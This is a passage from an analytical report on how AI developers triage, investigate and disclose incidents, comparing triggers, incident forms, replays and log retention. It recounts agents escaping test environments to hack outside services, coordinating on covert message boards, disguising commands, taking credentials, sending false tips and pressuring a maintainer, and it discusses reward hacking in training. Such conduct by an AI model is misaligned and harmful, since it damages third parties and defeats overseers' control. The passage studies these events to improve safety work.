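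Airlines have been investigating near-misses for longer than AI developers have. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident includes occurrences that "could have affected the safety of operation", so an event can count even if nothing went wrong in the end. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of whether airlines become safer with experience of near-misses. According to the headline, airlines learn from close calls, but not as well as they could. The researchers warn that success makes organisations complacent, because managers settle into routines and look less for improvements.

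Airlines learn from at least some near-misses, so the laboratory finding that people treat near-misses as successes doesn't hold everywhere. But airlines also have reporting systems, regulators and a shared understanding that a small error can kill hundreds of people, whereas most AI developers have built their incident processes recently and their staff seldom see anyone hurt. Aiyer and colleagues cite two other findings that may help AI developers. Reviewers show less outcome bias when they first consider what the decision-maker intended, and in medicine senior staff seem to show less of it than junior staff.

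The experiments on people tested students, online workers, members of the public and people connected with NASA, but no staff at AI developers. NASA's engineers are probably the best comparison, since they too manage complicated systems under pressure to launch, but it is still a guess how strong these effects would be in an AI laboratory.

### Whether AI models look before they act

A developer could also have an AI model review alerts first, so it matters whether the description of an event affects a model's decision to investigate too. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both companies have since released stronger models.

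Each model played a professional who was about to launch a system in healthcare, fraud detection, cybersecurity, content moderation or drug discovery. The model could inspect the safety evidence first or launch without doing so. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied four things: the probability that inspection would reveal a problem, the severity of the problem, the penalty for inspecting and how the prompt presented the evidence. Each model went through the resulting 900 scenarios five times.

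When the prompt offered a named safety report, Opus inspected it 96.3% of the time, Sonnet 72.3%, GPT-5.5 68.4% and o3 48.3%. Severity made the most difference. As it rose from negligible to high, o3's inspection rate went from 15% to 89% and Sonnet's from 51% to 98%. Probability mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet, while Opus nearly always inspected. Yet almost all of the models' explanations described the choice as an expected-value calculation, in which probability should count as much as severity.

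Tafveez acknowledges a flaw in the severity scale. The lower levels describe problems of documentation, accuracy or quality, while the highest describes systematic bias against a protected group and the legal risk it creates. The type of harm changes as well as its size, so a model might react to the word "bias" or to the legal risk rather than to the greater severity. But most of the increase in inspection came between the low and medium levels, which both concern the quality of the system's output. The flaw therefore casts more doubt on the results at the highest level than on the general pattern.

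The models may be more sensitive to probability than the averages suggest. If every problem would cause a failure after launch, inspecting would be worth 150 points times the probability, minus the cost of inspecting. Before costs, that is 15 points when the probability is 10% and 105 when it is 70%. With costs of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, a model that maximized expected points would inspect in half of the scenarios at 10% and in all of them at 70%, an increase of 50 percentage points. But a negligible problem affects no users, and a low-severity one does no direct harm. If problems at those two levels never caused a failure, probability would be irrelevant in half of the scenarios, and the ideal average increase would be about 25 percentage points, close to Sonnet's 21.

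Between 74% and 97% of matched scenarios had the same result however the evidence was presented, but presentation mattered more in close cases. When a model had skipped scattered background records, Tafveez changed the prompt to mention that a particular report might exist. The models then chose to inspect in 48% to 80% of these cases, but mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. A company that asks a model why it closed a ticket may therefore not learn that the wording influenced the decision.

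These percentages come from about 25 cases per model. Tafveez selected cases where a change could matter, so the percentages don't show how often wording matters in general. The two versions also had to state the probability and severity in slightly different words, which could explain part of the effect.

Tafveez also tested whether a model would avoid evidence that created a duty to act. When inspection lost no points and created no duties, all four models always inspected. Deducting 60 points for inspecting reduced this to between 18% and 72%. A duty to fix any problem had less effect. Without the deduction, the duty cut o3's rate to 40% if the project might be delayed or cancelled as a result, but only to 86% without the threat of cancellation. It had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Opus. With the deduction, the duty raised GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 55% in the version with possible cancellation.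 Tafveez suggests that the language of obligation may make inspection seem like normal procedure. However, the models did not face the risk of lawsuits that developers do.

The prompts stated the choice, the probability and the cost. In real triage, nobody supplies these details, and a model would first have to detect that information was missing. The experiment provides evidence about how models decide whether to look further, but a developer would have to test its own triage model on its own tickets to know how often the model skips something important.

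### Wording for an incident form

A form can counter some of these effects by asking for facts that a busy engineer would leave out. The wording below is based on the evidence above and is short enough to complete in about ten minutes, but nobody has tested it on AI incidents.

| Question on the form | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| What did the system do, and which limit did that break? Leave out causes and consequences. | Keeps the first label from naming a cause |
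| What prevented harm: a safeguard meant for this, a person who noticed, a circumstance unrelated to safety, or don't know? What is the evidence? | Separates a working safeguard from luck |
| What small change in circumstances would have led to serious harm? How much harm? | Makes the narrow escape visible |
| Did we expect this to happen as often as it does? | Records the bad news that a working safeguard can hide |
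| Which log would show whether it has happened before? Has anyone checked it? | Names a specific record to inspect |
| What is the suspected cause, and what is the evidence? "Not yet known" is an acceptable answer. | Keeps a guess from becoming a finding |
| What would it cost to look further, and what is the expected cost of not looking? | Shows the choice as both a saving and a loss |

The second question resembles the classification in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real), which sorts cybersecurity near-misses partly by whether a person or a system intervened. A form for AI incidents also needs an option for cases where neither intervened.

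The loss so far and the legal reporting decision should go on a second page, which the reviewer opens after deciding whether to investigate. For an ordinary overnight alert, this order lets the reviewer consider the fault before learning that it did no damage. It won't work for an event everybody in the office already knows about, and a team dealing with an emergency shouldn't wait for this process.

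The questions shouldn't push every answer towards alarm. If every ticket describes a near-disaster, staff will stop believing them. A team whose safeguard worked should also be able to write that it did. The word "serious" in the third question lets people answer "none that we can think of", which is the right answer for a chatbot's garbled table.

With this form, the engineer's ticket about the booking agent would read roughly as follows:

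"A test agent logged in to the live booking system, which its instructions prohibited, and read eleven bookings. Its task didn't require any changes, but we know of no safeguard that would have prevented them. An agent testing cancellations could have cancelled real reservations. We thought test agents had no access to live systems. Nobody has checked the login records for test accounts, which would show whether this has happened before. The address in the settings file was wrong, but we don't yet know why the password worked. Checking the other agents' passwords would take about an hour."

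## Deciding inside the company whether an alert is investigated

Once an engineer has filled in the form, someone has to decide whether to investigate the event further. That person usually has an hour or less and incomplete information. It helps if the company has settled beforehand who decides, what they check and which alerts they can't close alone.

### Triage as a procedure

An overnight alert from a test of an AI agent normally goes to whoever is on call. That person may know the monitoring tools well but not what the test was for. The team running the test knows what the agent was supposed to do, but it wants the test to finish. It makes sense to send the alert to both, and to keep it in a record that other teams can search.

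In the first hour, staff can usually find out:

- what the system did, according to its logs
- whether it is still doing it
- which limit it broke, if any
- whether it could affect anyone outside the company
- whether another team has seen the same thing

When staff decide whether to investigate an alert, they usually can't find out the root cause or the total damage. If a triage rule depends on either, they will have to guess, and the easiest guess is that the incident was minor.

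The person on call should be free to close a false alarm, meaning an alert about something that didn't happen. A real event that looks harmless needs more care. The hotel-booking agent did log in to a live system, so the engineer who corrected the address should need the agreement of somebody outside the team to close the ticket. Reviewing most tickets would take that second person about ten minutes.

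Whoever closes an alert should write down the reason, the evidence for it and anything left unchecked. If the same behaviour appears a month later, the next person on call can see whether the old reason still holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what to put in an incident report and what to keep for investigators. It emphasises the tools an agent used and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), which can help identify a cause. Staff should save these records before they repair anything, because a repair can erase them.

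The team should pass the alert to someone outside the team if any of the company's written triggers applies, if the team can't explain the event by the end of the day, or if any team member objects to closing the ticket.

### What OpenAI's staff decided before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models escaped from a test called ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates of the alerts and decisions before and after the breach.

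| Date (2026) | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
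| 5 July | A shared server had failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
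| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's own inquiry | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly attributed the break-in to its models |
| 26 August | | OpenAI published the technical report |

On 27 June, the responders already knew that agents were leaving each other messages on the shared server and using it to move around the network. OpenAI gives no reason in its account of that day for the advice to let the run continue, and its table of key events leaves out the alert.

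The staff may have taken the network scan as a sign that the test was working normally, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. They may also have been reluctant to stop the run because that would waste the computing time already spent on it. But without a written reason, nobody can tell whether they considered the message board and dismissed it or never thought about it.

The response on 5 July was faster but still too narrow. Staff saved the server's storage, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both seen it. So they repaired the server without asking why agents that should have been working separately were cooperating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),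 rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the board. By 8 July the agents had made a new one.

The railroads in the 1989 audit had a similar problem, since their safety offices didn't collect damage figures that the repair shops already had. At OpenAI the missing information was a description of behaviour, which is harder to pass on than a number because whoever sees the behaviour has to recognise that it matters.

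OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should have". The post accepts considerably more blame, because "should have" means that someone made the wrong decision on the information available. California's Attorney General alleges much the same in the state's lawsuit over the breach, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem.

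When OpenAI questioned Hugging Face on 17 July, it wanted to know whether it was itself a victim, and apparently nobody yet suspected that it might be the source. The connection was made three days later, after the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July, while its investigation was still under way. Making the connection on 17 July would have been too late for Hugging Face, but a search of recent test logs that day might have cut short the agents' progress into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted from 13 to 19 July.

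### What a different trigger would have changed

OpenAI could have required staff to stop any run in which agents communicated through an unapproved channel, and to explain the behaviour before restarting it. Under that rule, what responders knew on the day of the 27 June alert would have required them to stop the run. This would have been two weeks before the first intrusion at Hugging Face, and the server might not have failed on 4 July.

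Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach, however. OpenAI halted the activity on 5 July, fixed what it had found and resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. A pause in June followed by the same sort of repair could easily have led to the same breach a week earlier. The explanation the rule requires is more useful than the pause. To explain the message board, somebody would have had to ask whether it had appeared in other runs, and could then have found the team that saw it in May.

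All of this is easy to see after the breach, so a reviewer trying to judge the staff's decision fairly would want to know how many similar alerts they handled that month. If they had seen fifty network scans from hacking tests and all fifty were harmless, the advice to continue would look more reasonable, although the message board would still distinguish this alert from the others. OpenAI's account of the decision doesn't give that number. A company can check its own triage by removing the outcomes from twenty old tickets, including a few that ended badly, and asking engineers from another team which runs they would have stopped. The June alert wouldn't work in this test because it is now so well known that the engineers would probably recognize it.

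OpenAI writes that if its current monitoring of models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. Staff had also already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so another would have helped only if they had treated it differently.

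### What look-back reviews found

OpenAI's responders had an alert to judge, but many events don't raise one. A developer may find those events only through a look-back review, which searches old records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented example.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It examined 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the most serious, a model took credentials from a real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, had identified the three incidents by the second, and notified the affected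 organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Finding it took two days. The company acknowledges that it could have discovered the problem sooner by monitoring in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly, but it apparently had no strong reason to look until OpenAI's disclosure. This is an example of one company helping to protect another's customers by publishing its own failure, which is consistent with the economic argument for sharing.

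A look-back review also has its own threshold, because reviewers must decide what to search for. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of how it widened the search. The reviewers began with hacking tests, then added other tests in which a model could have reached the internet. They first looked for incidents as severe as those in July and found none. They then searched for milder cases, such as a model using a real website in a way nobody intended.

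That last search produced the visa applications and the false police tip. The model had sent the tip on 18 July, five days before the review started, so it sat in the records for more than two months during the review. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but it meant that the three incidents in the first announcement were only a partial count. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that the count from hacking tests alone had risen to four by September.

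OpenAI also searched its records, including millions of past model runs. By 28 July it had found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

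In the weeks after the breach, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported such incidents months after they happened.

### How long detection and notice took

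In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six further cases. In one, a model uploaded a file to a public website so it could cite the file in its answer. This happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The table compares this case with the others.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When outsiders heard from the developer |
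|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| File uploaded for a citation (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Three hacking-test incidents (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

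In Anthropic's cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company knew of the problem. The Philadelphia police called the 81-day wait "unacceptable", and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic found the tip. Most of the visa applications went unnoticed for about 13 months, and officials heard about them within a couple of weeks of their discovery. Legal deadlines that run from discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

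The uploaded-file case is an exception, because OpenAI published it almost four months after discovering it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic described the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, but Anthropic can take little credit for the limited impact. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached a detective, and the State Department didn't process the visa forms because they were incomplete. In these near-misses, any safeguard that worked belonged to somebody else, and Anthropic had no way of knowing that it would work.

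### One alert and five triggers

A company can define the trigger for an internal investigation in several ways. The table shows how five of these definitions would apply to the 27 June alert, using only what OpenAI's staff could have known that day.

| Trigger | Question for staff | Answer on 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Realised loss | Has anyone lost anything? | Not as far as they knew |
| Potential severity | How bad could this have been? | Very bad, unless they trusted the test's isolation |
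| Surprise | Did the system do something we thought it couldn't or wouldn't do? | Yes, the messages, though not the scan |
| Repetition | Has this happened before? | Yes, if they could find out what the team saw in May |
| Crossing a boundary | Did the system break a limit set for it? | Yes |

Realised loss works worst as a trigger for investigation. The agents had taken administrator-level control of the server the day before, but staff discovered this only on 5 July. A trigger based on loss would have missed a loss that had already happened, because nobody had yet looked for it.

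Staff could instead score alerts by potential severity, which is useful when they can agree on a plausible bad outcome. In June, what seemed plausible depended on how much they trusted the test's isolation. Anyone who believed the agents couldn't get out would have given the alert a low score, even though the alert itself was a reason to doubt that belief. Scoring severity as if the nearest safeguard had failed would avoid some of this circularity.

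Surprise is a useful reason to investigate an alert because it can show that staff misunderstand the system, which may affect much more than one test. But surprise depends on who reads the alert, and it fades with repetition. An engineer who has seen ten agents leave messages for each other will no longer be surprised by the eleventh, even if nobody has explained the first. Companies can reduce this problem by writing down before a test what they expect the model to be unable to do.

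Staff need a shared record to recognise a repeated incident, and they can still draw the wrong conclusion from the repetition. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. OpenAI had known about the episode and said it hadn't disclosed it because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The resemblance is a defensible reason not to publish the same finding twice, but it would be a bad reason not to investigate, because a repeat suggests that the earlier fix didn't work or that nobody found the root cause.

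A boundary trigger works best on the June alert because staff could apply it within an hour, without estimating anything. But it only works if someone has already set the boundary. CoinGape reports that the instructions in Anthropic's website test prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal information, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Read literally, they set no boundary that the model crossed by sending the false tip. The federal guidance includes implicit limits for this reason, but staff then have to judge which limits are implied.

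A company could reasonably combine these criteria. A crossed boundary or a repeated unexplained event could start an investigation automatically, and any employee surprised by an alert could be entitled to request one. Potential severity is better suited to deciding how many people to assign. Realised loss mainly determines how quickly the company must contact those affected. Nobody has tested this combination, and it fits the June alert partly because that alert is the example used here.

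### Alert volume and the cost of stopping work

Broad triggers produce more alerts, and staff who receive too many will start closing them unread. The one published figure from a large developer is fairly encouraging. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. In five months it examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, many of them caused by deliberate tests (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). It raised none at the highest level. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* adds that the monitor caught every incident staff had reported, and others they had missed.

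A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Suppose each takes an hour to assess, and one in twenty then needs a six-day investigation. The assessments would take 125 working days and the investigations 300, so about four full-time staff could do both. If a lower threshold produced twenty times as many alerts, the assessments alone would need more than twenty people. The company would then have to automate part of the triage or accept that staff will only skim the alerts.

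These figures come from ordinary coding work. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the ExploitGym tests, where alerts would probably be more frequent because the models are trying to hack something. For such tests, a company might do better to ignore attacks on the intended target and alert only on activity elsewhere.

Pausing work is often more expensive than reading alerts. Suppose that stopping a test for two days costs $100,000 in idle computers and delay, and that a break-in at another company would cause $20 million in total harm. Pausing is worthwhile overall if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 0.5 percentage points. A developer that bears only a fifth of the harm gains from pausing only if the chance falls by more than 2.5 points. The team running the test may bear the whole delay and almost none of the harm, so it would rarely gain from pausing.

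The gap between private and social benefit that makes a developer under-investigate also exists inside a company. It is the main reason not to let staff responsible for a deadline close their own alerts. Even honest people under pressure will naturally prefer the explanation that lets them carry on.

OpenAI's decision in June isn't clear evidence of this conflict. OpenAI says the advice came from on-call response staff, and nothing in its account suggests that they had a stake in finishing the test. Independent staff can still make a poor decision if they lack a clear rule or don't know what another team saw a month earlier.

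Stopping later can be much more disruptive. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the breach. It also paused a major type of training for models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company described "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This doesn't prove that pausing in June was the better choice, because most alerts don't end in a breach. But a manager who considers only the disruption from pausing overlooks the chance of a far longer stoppage later.

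One simple arrangement is to let anyone stop a run but require someone outside the team to approve the restart. Staff can then act quickly on a suspicion, and the person who decides whether to restart isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

### What developers' own procedures now require

Before the breach, OpenAI had a written procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its published framework under California's SB 53. The framework lists several ways to detect a possible incident, including monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. An investigation includes finding the root cause. A written retrospective follows "if needed", and legal reporting is the last step.

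As a large developer, OpenAI must keep this commitment to find root causes, but whether it applies to an alert depends on how the alert is first classified. The framework's section on incidents leaves severity levels and triggers to an internal response plan. It also mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An alert from a security tool about a model's behaviour could fall under either plan, and OpenAI acknowledged after the breach that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into the traditional categories.

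OpenAI is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI safety plan. Possible triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around a third party's security controls. The agents' message board clearly counts as unauthorised coordination. The plan will also specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August, the company was still developing the severity levels.

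Under a new rule for the most severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The responders in June had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they could not have called the alert a false positive. But that alert came from a network tool, and it isn't clear that the rule would have covered it. The rule also determines only when to pause, so staff could still restart without an explanation if whoever approves the restart doesn't ask for one.

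Anthropic's commitments are less specific about decisions. After its July review, it promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better investigation tools and closer checks on the outside companies that build its tests. In October it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. These changes should help it notice incidents sooner, but its July post has no rule about who may close an alert.

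OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, also sets deadlines for publishing what the company finds. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators must assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. Asking what remains unknown is a good idea because it makes guesses harder to present as findings.

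OpenAI's deadline for publishing a case depends on how much work is left, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face breach would have been on this slower track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

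The most serious cases now have the loosest timetable, and a manager who wants to delay publication has a reason to call a case complex. Complex investigations do need more time, and other companies may have to repair their systems before the details become public. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. Making that notice compulsory within a few days would make the slower track much harder to misuse.

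Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if someone overrules them. This appeal protects staff who already know about an event and are willing to object. It would have done little on 27 June unless the team that had seen the message board in May also knew that on-call staff had just seen it again.

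## Finding root causes and deciding when to stop

If someone approves an investigation of the booking agent's login, the team would work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the agent's logs, the login records and the settings file before repairing anything else. The engineer has already overwritten the wrong address, so the original file may exist only in a backup.
2. Rebuild the timeline. Establish when the live address got into the file, when the agent logged in and who issued its password.
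3. List the contributing causes, meaning every condition that made the login possible or more likely.
4. Test them. On a copy of both systems, put one condition right at a time and see whether the login still succeeds.
5. Choose corrections, starting with conditions that could also lead to other events.
6. Check that the corrections worked, first by repeating the test and then by searching the login records a month later.

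A busy team will be tempted to skip the fourth step. OpenAI's repair of its shared server in July 2026 didn't hold, because the agents still had a reason to look for another route. OpenAI later identified a likely reason. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks in the test, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Time may explain part of the difference, since agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. Still, removing any impossible tasks would have addressed the agents' reason for looking, unlike repairing the server.

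### The records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts possible causes into three kinds and lists the records that investigators would use to test each. The paper uses "cognitive error" to mean a visible failure to notice, understand, decide or act. The term doesn't imply that a model thinks as a person does. The examples below apply the scheme to the booking agent.

| Kind of cause | Possible example | Records that would test it |
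|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded agents for finishing a task by any route | Training records, change logs, exact model version |
| Contextual factor | The settings file held a live address and the password worked there | Prompts, settings, records of the agent's tools and permissions |
| Cognitive error | The agent noted that the bookings looked real and carried on | The agent's reasoning and actions, in order |

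Without these records, an investigator may be unable to choose between explanations that call for different fixes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the email's hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

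Logs are often missing because the company deleted them on schedule. According to the August 2025 paper, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will normally store nothing. Anthropic took months to find its model's false police tip and visa applications. These came from its own tests, and it still had the transcripts, but similar events in a customer's account could have left no record under a 30-day rule.

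Other records were never in the developer's log. For instance, a browser agent's screenshots may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

The incident and the response to it can also damage the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a study of the Hugging Face breach by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the transcripts they examined were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own commands as small experiments in tampering. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model for safety, so the researchers couldn't question it.

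*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation starts, with longer storage for agents that do risky things such as spending money. The paper doesn't specify how long the initial period should be. Whatever the law requires, a reasonable minimum would be longer than the company usually takes to notice an incident, although keeping users' conversations for a year reduces their privacy.

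### Five whys and fault trees

The "five whys" method, which comes from Toyota, starts with the event and asks why it happened, then asks why of each answer, about five times. For the booking agent, the result might be:

- Why did the agent log in to the live system? Its settings had the wrong address.
- Why? An engineer copied them from a live agent.
- Why? There was no template for test agents.
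- Why? No team was responsible for test settings.
- Why? The company had added test agents faster than it had assigned staff to them.

Each answer may be true, and a template would be useful. But the questions never get to the password, because the first answer was about the address. If the first answer had been "its password worked there", the team would have reached a different conclusion. The method follows a single chain of causes, and whoever gives the first answer largely decides which one.

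A fault tree can show several chains of causes. The team writes the unwanted event at the top and the conditions for it underneath, marking whether the event needs all of them ("and") or any one of them ("or"). For a test agent to change a real booking, it must reach the live system, its password must work, and the system must accept the change. Suppose a wrong address sends one test run in 500 to the live system, and the other two conditions each hold half the time. If the conditions are independent, an average of one run in 2,000 will change a real booking.

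The calculation covers only the branches that someone drew. Suppose agents also look for the real website whenever the test copy fails to load, which happens in one run in 100. The true risk is then about one in 333, six times the estimate. Before 2026 a team could easily have left this branch out, yet Anthropic's model filed its visa applications in this way. Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when conditions share a cause. If a single faulty permission both makes the password work and lets the agent change bookings, those two conditions hold together half the time rather than a quarter.

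Teams tend to find the causes their training has taught them to expect. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and found that every one contained assumptions about how accidents happen. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions. A security team investigating an AI agent will look for vulnerabilities and probably find some, while researchers who study model behaviour will look at what the agent was trying to do. As a simple precaution, one person from each group can list the possible causes separately before they compare notes.

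### Runs that do not repeat

Ordinary software usually repeats a failure when given the same input, but a language model may not, because its output is partly random. Investigators can therefore restart the model many times from a saved point in the transcript and count how often it does the same thing.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This difference is good evidence that something about Mythos 5, and not only its situation,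 contributed to the attack.

A single run can also give a misleadingly good impression. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. The company cited this as one reason for cautious optimism about newer models. In later replays, the same model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

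Replays can also test a correction, but only in large numbers. If a behaviour doesn't appear in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Twenty clean replays are therefore compatible with a rate of 14%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300. Anthropic's review of hacking tests first found incidents in about one run in 23,500. To show directly that a correction had brought the rate below that, the company would need roughly 70,000 clean runs.

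Starting a replay just before the harmful act makes the behaviour common enough to measure, but the transcript has already gone wrong by then, and the model may only be continuing what it had begun. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Such replays measure what a model does in a bad situation, so the team needs other evidence of how often it gets into one.

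### A model's account of its own reasons

The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its actions, though investigators naturally read its written reasoning first. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. In one check, described in the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers edited a summary of the model's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall.

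Questioning the model afterwards has similar problems. Anthropic paused transcripts at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told the answer was a private note. It also answered general questions differently from pointed ones.

Investigators can try to read a model's internal activity instead, but the tools for this sometimes produce made-up explanations. Anthropic still puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. A model's stated reason is best treated as a possible cause that still needs a test. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic in a letter for evidence other than transcripts, because the model had reached a correct conclusion and then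 reasoned its way out of it.

### Causes that lie in training

Even if a team establishes what a model tends to do, the cause may lie months back in its training. OpenAI searched the training records of the model that drove the Hugging Face breach and found that it had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems outside its task. Both behaviours became more common over the training runs that OpenAI examined. These rewards could plausibly have led to the breach, because training strengthens rewarded behaviour, but the increase doesn't prove that they did.

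A stronger test is to train another model with the suspected cause added. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in the July incidents.

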